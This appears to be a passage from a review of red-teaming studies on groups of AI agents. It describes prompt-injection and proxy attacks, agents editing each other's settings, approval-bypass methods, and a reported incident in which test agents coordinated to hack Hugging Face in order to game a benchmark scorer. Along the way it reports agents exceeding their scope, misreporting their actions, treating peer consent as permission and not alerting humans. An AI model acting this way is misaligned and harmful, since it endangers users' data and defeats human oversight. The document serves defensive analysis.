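In Microsoft's proxy attack, the attacker worked through another agent, Charlie, and never contacted the victim, again named Bob. Bob held its principal's medical schedule, disability accommodation, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The attacker told Charlie that Charlie was Bob's onboarding buddy and should find out about Bob's set-up and report back.

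Instead of forwarding this message, Charlie introduced itself to Bob as a helpful colleague and wrote its own list of questions about what Bob's user needed. Over five messages, Bob disclosed all four kinds of private data and Charlie passed them to the attacker, all without the knowledge of Charlie's principal.

The effect resembles the laundering Triedman and colleagues described, except that these two agents served different people and neither worked for the other. Charlie also improved the attack, because its friendly questionnaire gave Bob a much better reason to answer than the attacker's short instruction would have.

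Testing Bob alone could reproduce part of this attack, although Microsoft Research holds that testing agents in isolation can't reproduce any of its four attacks. A tester could send Bob the same questionnaire and see whether it disclosed the data. That test wouldn't show that Charlie would write such a questionnaire for a stranger. The testers don't report asking Bob directly. If Bob would have told anyone who asked, the intermediary hid the attacker but wasn't needed to get the data.

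In other tests, agents gave the attacker summaries of private messages from other agents, in one case within seconds. Some also passed invented security alerts to their human principals, so the attacker reached those people without contacting them directly.

### Long exchanges and spreading messages

The Northeastern group tried four times to trap agents in a loop. When a tester asked Ash to watch its files until they stopped changing, it waited about three minutes, found no more changes and stopped. The tester then asked it to keep updating a file and monitoring that same file. Ash started two background programs that would never stop and reported that the set-up was complete. When the tester asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources, but left the two programs running.

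In the third attempt, Ash and another agent, Flux, compared notes on Discord. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. Ash identified the mistake but did nothing about it. Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes. This failure depends on a shared channel, so a test of Flux alone would probably have missed it.

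In the fourth, a tester told both agents to answer each other's messages and add a question each time. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. According to the later web version, the exchange lasted about an hour before the agents ended the scheduled tasks that kept it going. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* repeated the original figures, so they may well continue to circulate despite the correction.

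Even by the original figures, the loop used only about a third of the tokens that one ordinary task used in the budget experiments by Chen and colleagues, though the two studies may count tokens differently. The background programs were arguably more serious, since they kept running after the conversation ended. A red team that tests for loops should therefore also look for scheduled tasks and running programs that the agents have left behind.

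Microsoft's testers started a more expensive loop with a single message. They sent it to one agent as a relay game whose rules were to look up the principal's private wallet data, send it back, and pass the instructions on to another agent from the directory. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed its principal's data. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. The loop used over 100 model calls, charged to the victims' principals, and stopped only when the agents reached their limits on tool use.

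This usefully adds to laboratory studies of self-spreading instructions, because the agents were already in use and chose the next victim themselves. It is weaker evidence of how fast an attack could grow, because each agent passed the message to one other agent, so the attack moved through the group in a line and didn't multiply as in the *AgentWorm* projection. The 30-minute wait evidently didn't slow the message, presumably because it applied to forum posts and the attack travelled by private message.

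### A rulebook that the attacker could edit

The clearest case of unsafe practices spreading in *Agents of Chaos* began when a tester offered to help the agent Ash write a constitution for running the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the document itself was on a public website, where the tester could change it at any time.

The tester then added special days with set behaviours for agents. On one, a security test day, Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it sent Flux emails to try to do this. The tester also added a table of banned members with invented offences. When the tester asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including one of the researchers.

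The two versions also differ here. In the first, Ash readily complied with the special days. In the later version, Ash refused about half the time, and after each refusal the tester reworded the rules, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, until it complied. Both versions show that the attack was possible, but the later one describes a patient attacker who learned from failures. Limiting how often the document could change, or alerting the owner after a refusal, might have stopped that attacker but would have done little against the one in the first version.

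When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash sent them the link and explained the rules without being told to. The researchers see this as extending the attacker's control to a second agent, Jarvis. This claim goes further than the evidence, since the case study records that Jarvis received the link but not that it followed the rules.

A saved link is harder to detect than the saved instructions in *AgentWorm*. A scan of Ash's memory on the day it saved the link would have found a reference to a harmless document. If Ash had saved a fixed copy and required its owner's approval for changes, the later edits would have had no effect.

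After the two weeks had ended, a tester impersonated Ash's owner and described a made-up emergency involving a dangerous person. Ash emailed a warning to its whole contact list. It also tried to post on Moltbook, a public social network for agents, but the network had suspended its account for another reason. Within minutes, participants were asking what had happened.

This test used a fictional name, so it probably harmed nobody. Still, although the agents' virtual machines protected the owners' computers, they did not stop messages from leaving the experiment. Earlier, Ash had posted publicly about the password incident, and an outside agent had put Ash on a list of offenders for stealing credentials.

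### Warnings that spread

Agents can pass on good practices in the same way. A tester separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to deal with their emails, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug recognised the same request in Mira's summary and warned that the tester was probing their file systems. Mira agreed and said it would refuse such requests in future.

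The researchers found no lasting record of this policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira might have complied again in a new conversation. A red team could check by repeating the request after a restart, rather than relying on the agent's promise to change.

Something similar happened on a larger scale among Microsoft's agents. One agent began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, although its standing instructions included only a general duty to protect its principal's data. After agents discussed the testers' attacks, another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Some new agents picked up these norms before they encountered any attack.

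Microsoft Research reasonably describes this as an early sign of a defence, but gives no success rates from before and after the manifesto. The agents that refused might have done so anyway, for instance because they had already seen the attack. A clean test would be to restore the platform twice from the same backup, delete the manifesto from one copy, and run the same attacks on both.

The false accusation also spread as a warning. An agent that becomes more careful whenever its peers raise an alarm will be harder to rob, but a false alarm will also turn it against an innocent agent more easily. A test of protective norms should therefore include false alarms and count how many agents act on them.

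### Attacks that failed

*Agents of Chaos* also describes five cases in which the attack failed or an agent refused. Two were the email about a stolen account and Doug's refusal to move the file. In a third, a tester tried to get an agent to publish a message that would make other agents reveal their identifiers and spread a false story. The tester hid the instructions in encoded text, then in an image, and tried invented configuration commands and fake administrator tags to get the agent to carry out other forbidden requests. The agent decoded or read all of these, including more than 14 variations on the fake tags, and refused.

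In the fourth, Ash refused to send an email with a forged sender address, even after the tester explained that it was a harmless exercise. The fifth involved Jarvis, which had already sent a stranger a bank account number. A tester asked it to correct that number by editing the stored email directly. Jarvis shared storage with the email server, but insisted on using only the normal interface.

The agents mostly refused requests they could recognise as attacks and accepted those that looked like ordinary requests for help. Ash refused to forge a name in an email but deleted its own files for someone using a false name. Lupinacci and colleagues similarly found that a command worked better after another agent had removed the suspicious text around it. The live cases are weaker evidence, because the failed attacks also asked for more obviously harmful things. They still suggest that a red team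 with limited time should try polite, plausible requests before elaborate disguises.

### Tracing an attack across the network

Suppose Bob's principal discovers that a stranger knows her medical schedule. Bob's messages lead to Charlie, and only Charlie's lead to the attacker. An investigator who could read both agents' messages could trace the leak quickly, but Bob's principal can't read Charlie's. Searching the network for the wording of the questions Bob received wouldn't find the attacker either, because Charlie wrote them itself.

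Tracing other attacks requires different records. In the relay game, each agent sees only who sent it the message and where it sent the message next. Once the message has gone full circle, even the first victim has received it from another victim. In the false accusation, the public thread points to Bob, and the evidence against the attacker is in private messages to Bob and a few others. With the three auditors, an investigator would probably need registration details to connect the accounts.

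The software should record who wrote to whom and when, which incoming messages the sending agent had already read, and which tools it used. Senders and times alone can't always establish cause, because an agent that runs every few minutes may read a dozen messages before it writes one. The agents' own accounts aren't reliable enough to replace these records. Ash reported deleting an email that was still in the mailbox, and one of Microsoft's agents claimed to have completed a verification for which the logs contained no evidence.

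Microsoft could collect such records because all the agents used its platform. When agents belong to different companies and communicate by email, no one has the whole record, and the companies would have to agree in advance to combine their parts. A central record also creates a risk, since it would contain the medical details that the attacker wanted. The operator could reduce this risk by storing references to messages and restricting who can open the text.

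### How far the evidence goes

The Northeastern researchers aimed to prove that weaknesses exist, not to estimate failure rates. They argue that a single example is enough to do this, and the exercise succeeded for that purpose. Dividing the eleven main cases by all sixteen would not give a valid success rate, because the researchers selected the cases, made many other attempts, and didn't record every failure.

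Agents of Chaos was published with its conversation logs, so readers can check its claims. Its *Suggestions* collects corrections proposed after comparing the paper with the logs, including a category for claims that the logs contradict. The changes to the length of the relay and to Ash's refusals show why this comparison is worthwhile. Microsoft Research published a shorter account with selected examples, which gives outsiders less to check.

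The closest figure to a success rate in Microsoft's account comes from the relay game, which succeeded with all six agents. These weren't independent tests, because the message passed from one agent to the next in a single chain. Even if they had been, a true success rate as low as 61% would produce six successes out of six 5% of the time. Microsoft also doesn't say how the testers chose the six agents or whether earlier versions of the message had failed.

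Neither exercise supports a ranking of models. Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, was involved in seven of the eleven Northeastern cases, so that model had many more chances to fail than Claude Opus 4.6. Agents on the two models also had different owners and chat servers. Microsoft's agents ran on models ranging from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to newer GPT-5-class models, and the account doesn't specify which model each victim ran on. If most victims ran on GPT-4o, the results may have limited relevance to newer models, some of which Wang and Mannby found much harder to persuade.

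On a platform in continuous use, each attack changes the agents that the next one faces. The manifesto grew out of earlier attacks, so an attack in the third week faced better-prepared agents than the same attack in the first. The order of the tests can therefore affect their results, and a tester can only undo the changes by restoring a backup.

### Microsoft's proposed mitigations

Microsoft Research proposes changes to the platform, the agents and the models, along with a reliable way for people to intervene. The last column of the table compares each proposal with what happened in the exercise.

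| Proposal | Attack it might stop | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how far and how fast a message can travel | Relay game | A rewritten request would start a new count unless the platform linked it to the original |
| Quarantine agents in a suspected outbreak | Relay game, false accusation | A false alarm would isolate honest agents |
| Make agents require a stated reason before they act | Auditors, intermediary | Both attackers gave a reason |
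| Check that sources are independent and make false identities harder to create | Auditors | Most of the agents in the false accusation were real |
| Train models to treat other agents' messages as untrusted | All four | Agents might also ignore honest warnings and refuse useful work |
| Trace messages and record where information came from | Intermediary, false accusation | Tracing finds the attacker after the data has gone |

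The account reports no test of any of these measures and describes defence as an open problem. The closest evidence comes from the limits on tool use already in place, which ended the relay game only after all six agents had disclosed their data. A lower limit might have stopped it sooner, but could also interrupt long, legitimate tasks.

A company that controls the whole platform could test a defense directly without much difficulty. Its testers could restore two copies from one backup, add the defense to one of them, and run the same attack many times in each, counting the agents reached and the private items disclosed. They would also need to run ordinary work through both copies to see whether the defense disrupts it. For example, a limit of two agents per message would have stopped the relay game early, but it would also break any honest task that needs three.

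## Tests of products in use and of the human approval step

Many organisations buy their agent software, so the vendor's default settings often determine which agents can call one another and when a person has to approve an action. Since late 2025, security researchers have attacked several of these products. Their reports contain hardly any success rates, but they show which permission boundaries failed and how the vendors responded.

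### Reaching one agent through its supervisor

Amazon Bedrock Agents is a service for building agents. Customers can place several agents under an orchestrator, which Amazon calls a supervisor. In one mode, every request goes to the supervisor. In the other, a router sends simple requests straight to the most suitable agent and the rest to the supervisor. In both modes, the user describes a task and the system chooses the agent. The supervisor's default instructions also forbid it to reveal its agents or tools.

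Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* (April 2026) describes how researchers from the security company Palo Alto Networks crossed both boundaries. As ordinary users of a chat window, they attacked a training example published by Amazon, in which a supervisor directs three agents that forecast energy use, give advice on solar panels and reduce peak demand.

The attack had four stages. The researchers first worked out the mode from how the system handled a test request. They then got the supervisor to describe in general terms what its agents could do, which revealed their roles but not their names. In the third stage, they worded a request so that it reached the agent they chose unchanged, and in the fourth, that agent acted on it. One agent paraphrased its instructions, and another described its tools and the inputs they needed. The solar agent created a false support ticket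 asking for a refund and free credits, although its ticket tool was meant only for solar faults that the agent couldn't resolve itself.

The ticket is the most serious of these results, but it is only a request for money. The test didn't include whoever processes the tickets, so it doesn't show that anyone would have paid.

The early stages of an attack may matter more than they seem to. In many of the most damaging attacks by Microsoft's AI Red Team, the testers first had to find out how the system was built, which they could often do just by asking.

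Unit 42 had left off two of Amazon's protections: a filter for prompt attacks and a step that screens requests before the agents see them. With the filter on, all the attacks failed, and Unit 42 reports no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. This is reassuring for customers who use the filter, but the researchers wrote those attacks for a system without one. In the privacy simulations by Zhang and Yang, a defence that stopped nearly every existing attack did much worse once the attacker adapted to it. Customers would also want to know how many legitimate requests the filter blocks.

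SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* reports that the starter toolkit for AgentCore, another Amazon platform for agents, created permissions so broad that any agent could read and alter every other agent's memory. A filter would not help with this weakness, because an attacker who controls one agent can use its permissions without persuading the other agents of anything.

### A remote agent with too many questions

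A Bedrock customer controls all the agents in its application. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, connects agents that may belong to different organisations and lets them exchange several messages during a task. In October 2025, Unit 42 tested what a hostile agent could do during such an exchange.

The researchers built a financial assistant that held a user's investment data and could buy shares. It passed requests for market news to a second agent, a research assistant that the attacker controlled. The user's request, which covered only news, set the boundary.

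In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions before it delivered the news. The financial assistant's answers disclosed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't ordered. The user would normally have seen only the news summary, because the messages between the agents appeared in a view meant for developers.

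Unit 42 calls this agent session smuggling and says that it exploits trust between agents rather than a flaw in A2A. It had not seen the technique used in real attacks. Both agents were the researchers' own, so the demonstrations show what the protocol permits but are little evidence of how any company's product would behave. For instance, a real broker might not let an agent buy shares without the customer's confirmation.

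Unit 42 acknowledges that signed identity cards for agents, one of the proposed defences, would expose an impostor but not a genuine agent that turns hostile. Another proposal is to compare each incoming instruction with the user's original request and end the conversation if the instruction strays from that request. This might catch an order to buy shares during a request for news. Follow-up questions are harder to distinguish from ordinary work, and Jha, Triedman and colleagues got past similar checks by making a harmful step look useful for the task.

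### Coding agents that edit each other's settings

Some developers use two coding assistants on the same project, perhaps to have one check the other's work. Each assistant loads its settings from files, including the commands it may run without asking. Vendors have begun to stop assistants from changing their own settings without the user's permission.

In September 2025, Johann Rehberger showed in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, that this protection didn't cover a second assistant's settings. A planted instruction made GitHub Copilot change Claude Code's configuration. When the developer next started Claude Code, it loaded the new configuration and ran the attacker's code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings.

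Copilot was allowed to write files in the project, and Claude Code was allowed to read its own settings. A tester who examined either assistant alone would probably have found that it protected its own settings and passed it. Working independently, Kaplan (March 2026) found in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex generally refused to weaken their own settings but would weaken each other's.

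Administrators can keep the settings of Claude Code and Codex outside the project, where project files can't override them. This protection is off by default, and administrators have to set it up separately for each assistant.

### Agents that recruit one another

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets, among other things. Its Now Assist agents can look for other agents to help with a task. In late 2025, AppOmni, a company that sells security for business software, tested whether a user with few permissions could exploit this ability.

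The user could create tickets but not read other people's. Aaron Costello of AppOmni wrote a ticket as this user and planted instructions in its description. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. The agent couldn't carry out the planted instructions alone, so the system found a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the text of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, where he could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

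The boundary failed because the agents worked with the permissions of the administrator who started the task. Like the theft of the €4,800, this falls outside the strict definition of a confused deputy, since the administrator was allowed to read the confidential ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email records out of the company.

Three default settings made the recruitment possible. The available language models supported the search for other agents, agents in the same chat channel automatically joined one team, and newly published agents were visible to their teammates. AppOmni recommends dividing agents into small teams by task, so that an agent that reads outsiders' text can't call one that changes records. It also recommends that a person approve each sensitive action, because the attack works only when the agents' tools run without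 supervision.

### An open agent and a restricted one at Google

The Agent Development Kit (ADK) is Google's toolkit for building agents. The public can propose changes to its Python version on GitHub. In mid-2026, a triage agent read, labeled and commented on these proposals. Other agents had more power and started only when someone with a trusted account requested them in a comment.

The triage agent posted its comments from a trusted account, so an outsider who could influence those comments could start the restricted agents (Lisichkin, 2026, *I'll Just Call You*). Lisichkin's employer, Pillar Security, calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system.

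Lisichkin tested the handover in a copy of the system, though the weakness was certainly in the live one. The triage agent at first ignored his planted instructions, then followed them when he presented the handover as part of the project's normal procedure. Another researcher had already made the triage agent on Google's own site post a chosen marker, which is good evidence that the first step worked there too.

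The stolen access let an attacker edit other people's comments and post approvals in the automated reviewer's name, but not add code to the toolkit. Lisichkin therefore built a false record in which someone had asked for a review and the reviewer had found no problems. A maintainer who trusted that record might have accepted malicious code.

Google declined to pay a reward because a person still had to accept the code, but it strengthened the project's protections. It had meanwhile added two more automated processes with the same weakness. Anyone could trigger the first, which could then trigger the second. Both had access to the triage account's long-lived token and to credentials for Google's cloud service, which the first attack had not reached. Lisichkin reported this on 5 June. Google said that code also went through an internal review before it reached the codebase, which reduced the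 danger.

### What the vendors changed

| Product | Vendor's response | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock multi-agent applications | Amazon recommended its existing filter | The same attacks failed with the filter on |
| AgentCore starter toolkit | Amazon said the automatic permissions should never be used in production | Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, exploited them again two months later |
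| A2A | None reported, since the researchers found no flaw in the protocol | None reported |
| GitHub Copilot with Claude Code | Microsoft judged the finding not severe enough for immediate action | Kaplan found the same weakness in Claude Code and Codex six months later |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | ServiceNow called the behaviour intended and clarified its documentation | None reported |
| Google's ADK project | Google removed the second pair of processes and later confirmed a fix | Pillar Security confirmed the removal but reported no new attack |

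Only the Bedrock researchers repeated their attack with a defence in place. Pillar Security noted on 2 July that the access token for Google's triage account still had broader permissions than it needed. Google confirmed the fix on 21 July.

Amazon and ServiceNow largely left it to customers to choose safer settings. That is defensible for a product that customers configure themselves, but a company using one can't assume that a published finding has led to a fix. It needs to run the published attack against its own settings, preferably in a copy of the system, and repeat the test after each major update.

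### Three ways to get past a person

AppOmni and Unit 42 both recommend that a person approve dangerous actions. But Microsoft reported in June 2026 that, in twelve months of tests on deployed agent systems, its AI Red Team had exploited human approval bypass more consistently than any other failure. Microsoft names three causes and lists several controls but doesn't match them, so the pairing in the table is an interpretation.

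| Cause | Proposed control | What a red team can measure |
|---|---|---|
| The approver gets too many requests | Match the strictness of approval to how far the harm could spread and how hard it is to undo; look for unusual numbers of requests | The share of planted bad requests that people refuse, early and late in a session |
| The agent doesn't always ask | Use a fixed rule in the software to trigger the request | How often an action covered by the rule runs without a request |
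| Harmless-looking steps combine into a harmful result | Split bundled actions into parts for review; monitor the session as a whole | Whether anyone sees the combined effect before the last step |

### Tired approvers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the requests are probably for safe commands.

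Anthropic also tested how well people caught dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They stopped roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline.

These figures come from a company justifying its decision to make the classifier the default. A fair comparison would also need the number of safe commands the classifier blocked, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous one. The decline during a session fits Microsoft's first cause, but the testers let through more than four in five dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue can't be the main reason.

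Approval requests may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports from users of agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, and a few reports had both problems. These requests typically showed a command rather than its effect on the files, and a command that runs a script doesn't show what the script does.

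Microsoft recommends writing the approval request from the tool call instead of the agent's description, which an attacker may have influenced. This makes the request harder to falsify, but a literal tool call can still be hard to understand. The finance manager in the purchasing example needs to read that €6,000 will go to an account the company has never paid before.

Asking about more actions also adds work and may lower the share of bad ones the reviewer catches. Suppose strangers send the company 100 false invoices, 20 of them above €5,000 and 80 above €500. With the approval limit at €5,000, the manager sees 20 false invoices. If she is fresh and catches 17%, she stops between three and four. With the limit at €500, she sees 80, along with many more genuine invoices. If her rate drops to 5%, she stops four, so the company gains almost nothing for much more work. The example shows why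 Microsoft ties the strictness of approval to the possible harm. An unknown bank account is a better reason to ask for approval than a slightly larger sum. The catch rates come from people reviewing commands, so they may not apply to invoices.

Past approvals are also a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that someone who keeps approving may be tired, in a hurry or acting from habit. A product that stops asking about an action because the user has often approved it could therefore be treating fatigue as consent. One interviewee refused several requests, then couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the boundary when it continued by another route. Triedman and colleagues saw agents work around one another's refusals similarly. A test of an approval step should therefore continue after the person says no.

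A red team can borrow the design of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants follow an assistant through a simulated day with 18 actions. One group approves or denies every action, a second lets the assistant decide when to ask, and a third sets standing rules in advance. All the groups see the same descriptions of the actions, which makes the comparison fair. But the session lasts about 15 minutes, which is too short to detect a decline like the one Anthropic found after 50 requests. To detect one, a company would need to spread the planted requests over a normal working day.

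### Approvals that never happen

Microsoft's second cause is letting the model decide whether an action needs approval. Its decision can vary between runs, and an attacker can influence it. An attacker who can repeat a request can therefore keep trying until the payer does not request approval. A fixed rule in the software removes this variation because the same payment always triggers the same approval request.

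In several of Microsoft's engagements, an attack that began with outside content ran to completion with no human involvement after someone started the agent. Some of these attacks stole data or reached other systems. Clearer approval requests or less tired approvers would not have stopped them, because nobody was asked to approve the agent's actions.

A setting elsewhere in a product can also switch approval off. In ServiceNow, an administrator can require approval for a particular tool, but a separate system setting, when turned on, overrides this for any agent that has at least one unsupervised tool. According to AppOmni, the override is off by default. A tester should still trigger the action and see whether an approval request appears, because the tool's own settings page may not show the override.

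A fixed rule can also fail after it has triggered the request for approval. In Google's ADK, an attacker who could insert events into a session's history could forge the confirmation that a tool was waiting for. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, this was possible because the toolkit didn't check that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the confirmed details matched the original request. The entry rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists version 2.5.0 as fixed.

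Unit 42 recommends pausing the action and asking for confirmation through a separate channel that the model can't influence, such as a notification on the user's phone. This would keep the agent from rewording the request. The software still has to tie each approval to the exact action, or an attacker could use a genuine approval for a different one.

### Harmless steps that add up

The third cause is the hardest to deal with. If the stranger sends the purchasing company two false invoices for €4,800 each, the payer doesn't have to ask the finance manager about either one, although together they come to €9,600. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the general problem, in which each action is allowed but the last one completes something the user has forbidden.

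Microsoft proposes splitting bundled actions into their parts before asking for approval. This helps when a request such as "update the supplier's record and settle its invoices" hides a change of bank account. It doesn't help with the two invoices, because the attacker has already split the payment, so the approver needs to see the steps together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends reminding the person what they originally wanted and showing the combined consequence of the steps in terms they can check.

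For payments, a program can do this by adding up everything sent to one account in a week. Theft of information is harder to catch because the steps are of different kinds. One agent may read a confidential file, a second summarise it, and a third email the summary. If each agent keeps its own record and asks for its own approvals, the person sees a request to send an email but not where its contents came from. Microsoft found that most systems lacked the whole-session analysis needed to detect such a sequence.

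### What gets published

All the product cases in this section are successful attacks. Teams that fail to break a product have much less to write about, and none of these reports gives the number of failed attempts. The cases show that certain boundaries can fail, but not whether ServiceNow's agents are less safe than Amazon's.

Most of the researchers also work for companies that sell related products. Costello built AppOmni's product for monitoring agents, and Unit 42's reports advertise Palo Alto Networks' products. Commercial interest is more likely to affect which findings the companies publish and how alarming they make them sound than whether the findings are correct. ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour that AppOmni described, and Google accepted Pillar Security's reports.

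Vendors are also selective about what they publish. The AI Agent Index, a public survey of agent products, found no internal safety results and no third-party tests for ServiceNow's agents. The way a vendor classifies a finding also affects the public record. The forged-confirmation flaw in Google's product has a public identifier and a severity score. ServiceNow called its agents' behaviour intended, so a buyer who searched only databases of software flaws would probably miss it. That buyer might conclude that the vendor with more published flaws was less careful.

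Microsoft's team had an unusually broad view, but it describes the frequency of approval bypass only as "very high". It doesn't say how many systems it tested, how many had an approval step, or in how many the bypass worked. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that the same team described 80 operations on 100 products in January 2025. Those figures show how much testing the team did, but not how often its attacks succeeded.

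Approval bypass may also rank first partly because testers try it so often. An approval step stands between an attacker and the most harmful actions, so a competent tester will attack any that exists. If the team got past the step in 18 of 20 systems, approval is close to useless against a skilled attacker, whereas 18 of 60 would mean that most approval steps held. It is unclear from Microsoft's wording which is closer to the truth, and the difference matters to a company deciding how much to rely on its own finance manager.

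## The Hugging Face incident as evidence about agent groups

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack the company, and no outsider had sent them a malicious message. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well individual agents could exploit software flaws. The test became an unplanned observation of a very large group of agents, although OpenAI had not set out to red team a multi-agent system.

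The two main accounts came out on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a joint report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. It describes what the investigators learned in six days at OpenAI from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The other, a technical report by OpenAI, also covers the models' training and the later damage to the company's own systems.

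| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training began leaving each other notes in an internal service that supplied software packages |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using the service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents made the service fail; OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and restarted its cyber tests |
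| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task started a new board, where 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in three hours |
| 10 July | An agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the board |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, and some ran their own commands on its servers |
| 12 July | A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC, for unknown reasons |
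| 13 July | Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on the 16th; OpenAI connected it to its own agents on the 20th and said so publicly the next day |

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them (58%) took part in the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 were at most 3.5% of the total. These percentages don't predict how often another group would attack someone, because they come from a single group whose agents influenced one another.

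About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the incident is weak evidence of how its products behave.

### Why the agents attacked

In each ExploitGym task, the agent must retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. In some tasks, exploiting that flaw can't reveal the flag, so no agent can succeed within the rules. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. So agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved.

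The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's 22%, since no agent should be able to solve an impossible task. One likely reason is that OpenAI's scorer didn't check which flaw an agent had used, so agents could pass impossible tasks by breaking the rules.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, but they didn't know this. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

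OpenAI instead describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, as did Fortune (2026) in July. The two accounts may differ mostly in emphasis. An AI classifier labelled 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour as interested in the scorer, and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. The agents' motive matters for prevention because better protection of answer keys would not stop agents that are looking for the scorer.

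### How the agents influenced one another

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is unusually direct evidence of peer influence, since the agent in Check Point's experiment never cited a teammate as its reason. But the investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this awareness, so they can't say how many of the 700 agents knew they were breaking the rules.

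Only a few agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and decided to stay out. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but otherwise carried on.

Other agents provided practical help as well as an example to follow. Of the 100 agents in the busiest hour, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Agents also posted credentials and working methods, so some may have joined because the attack had become possible rather than because others were doing it, and the transcripts aren't enough to separate these effects.

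The shared credentials also created an escalation path without any delegation. According to OpenAI, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. A tester who mapped only the tasks that agents assign to each other would have missed this path.

Some agents treated the group's consent as a substitute for human approval. One announced a risky action, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Another found nothing on the board forbidding the use of certain stolen credentials and took this as permission. The group could also restrain its members. One agent asked whether it could use a hijacked account to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first seems to have complied.

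Almost no agents considered telling a person what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found three to six that did, and none of those reported it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or saw no way to do it.

Agents also pressured each other to make sacrifices. A coordinating agent had others find agents that were running out of budget and recruit them for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. One recruit agreed, then tried to delay. It decided to go ahead after another agent argued that the recruit's task was already lost and hundreds could benefit, but the investigators couldn't confirm that it went through with the experiment.

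Trust between the agents caused problems too. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys for signing messages and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

The model's training probably contributed to this. OpenAI had taught it to collaborate through an official tool, and its training overlapped with the first message board. In one of the training runs behind the model, serious unauthorised communication rose sharply. Agents without this training might have ignored the board, but Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

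### Problems with the transcripts

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, too many for the investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often accepted the attacking agents' point of view. They noticed no lies, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

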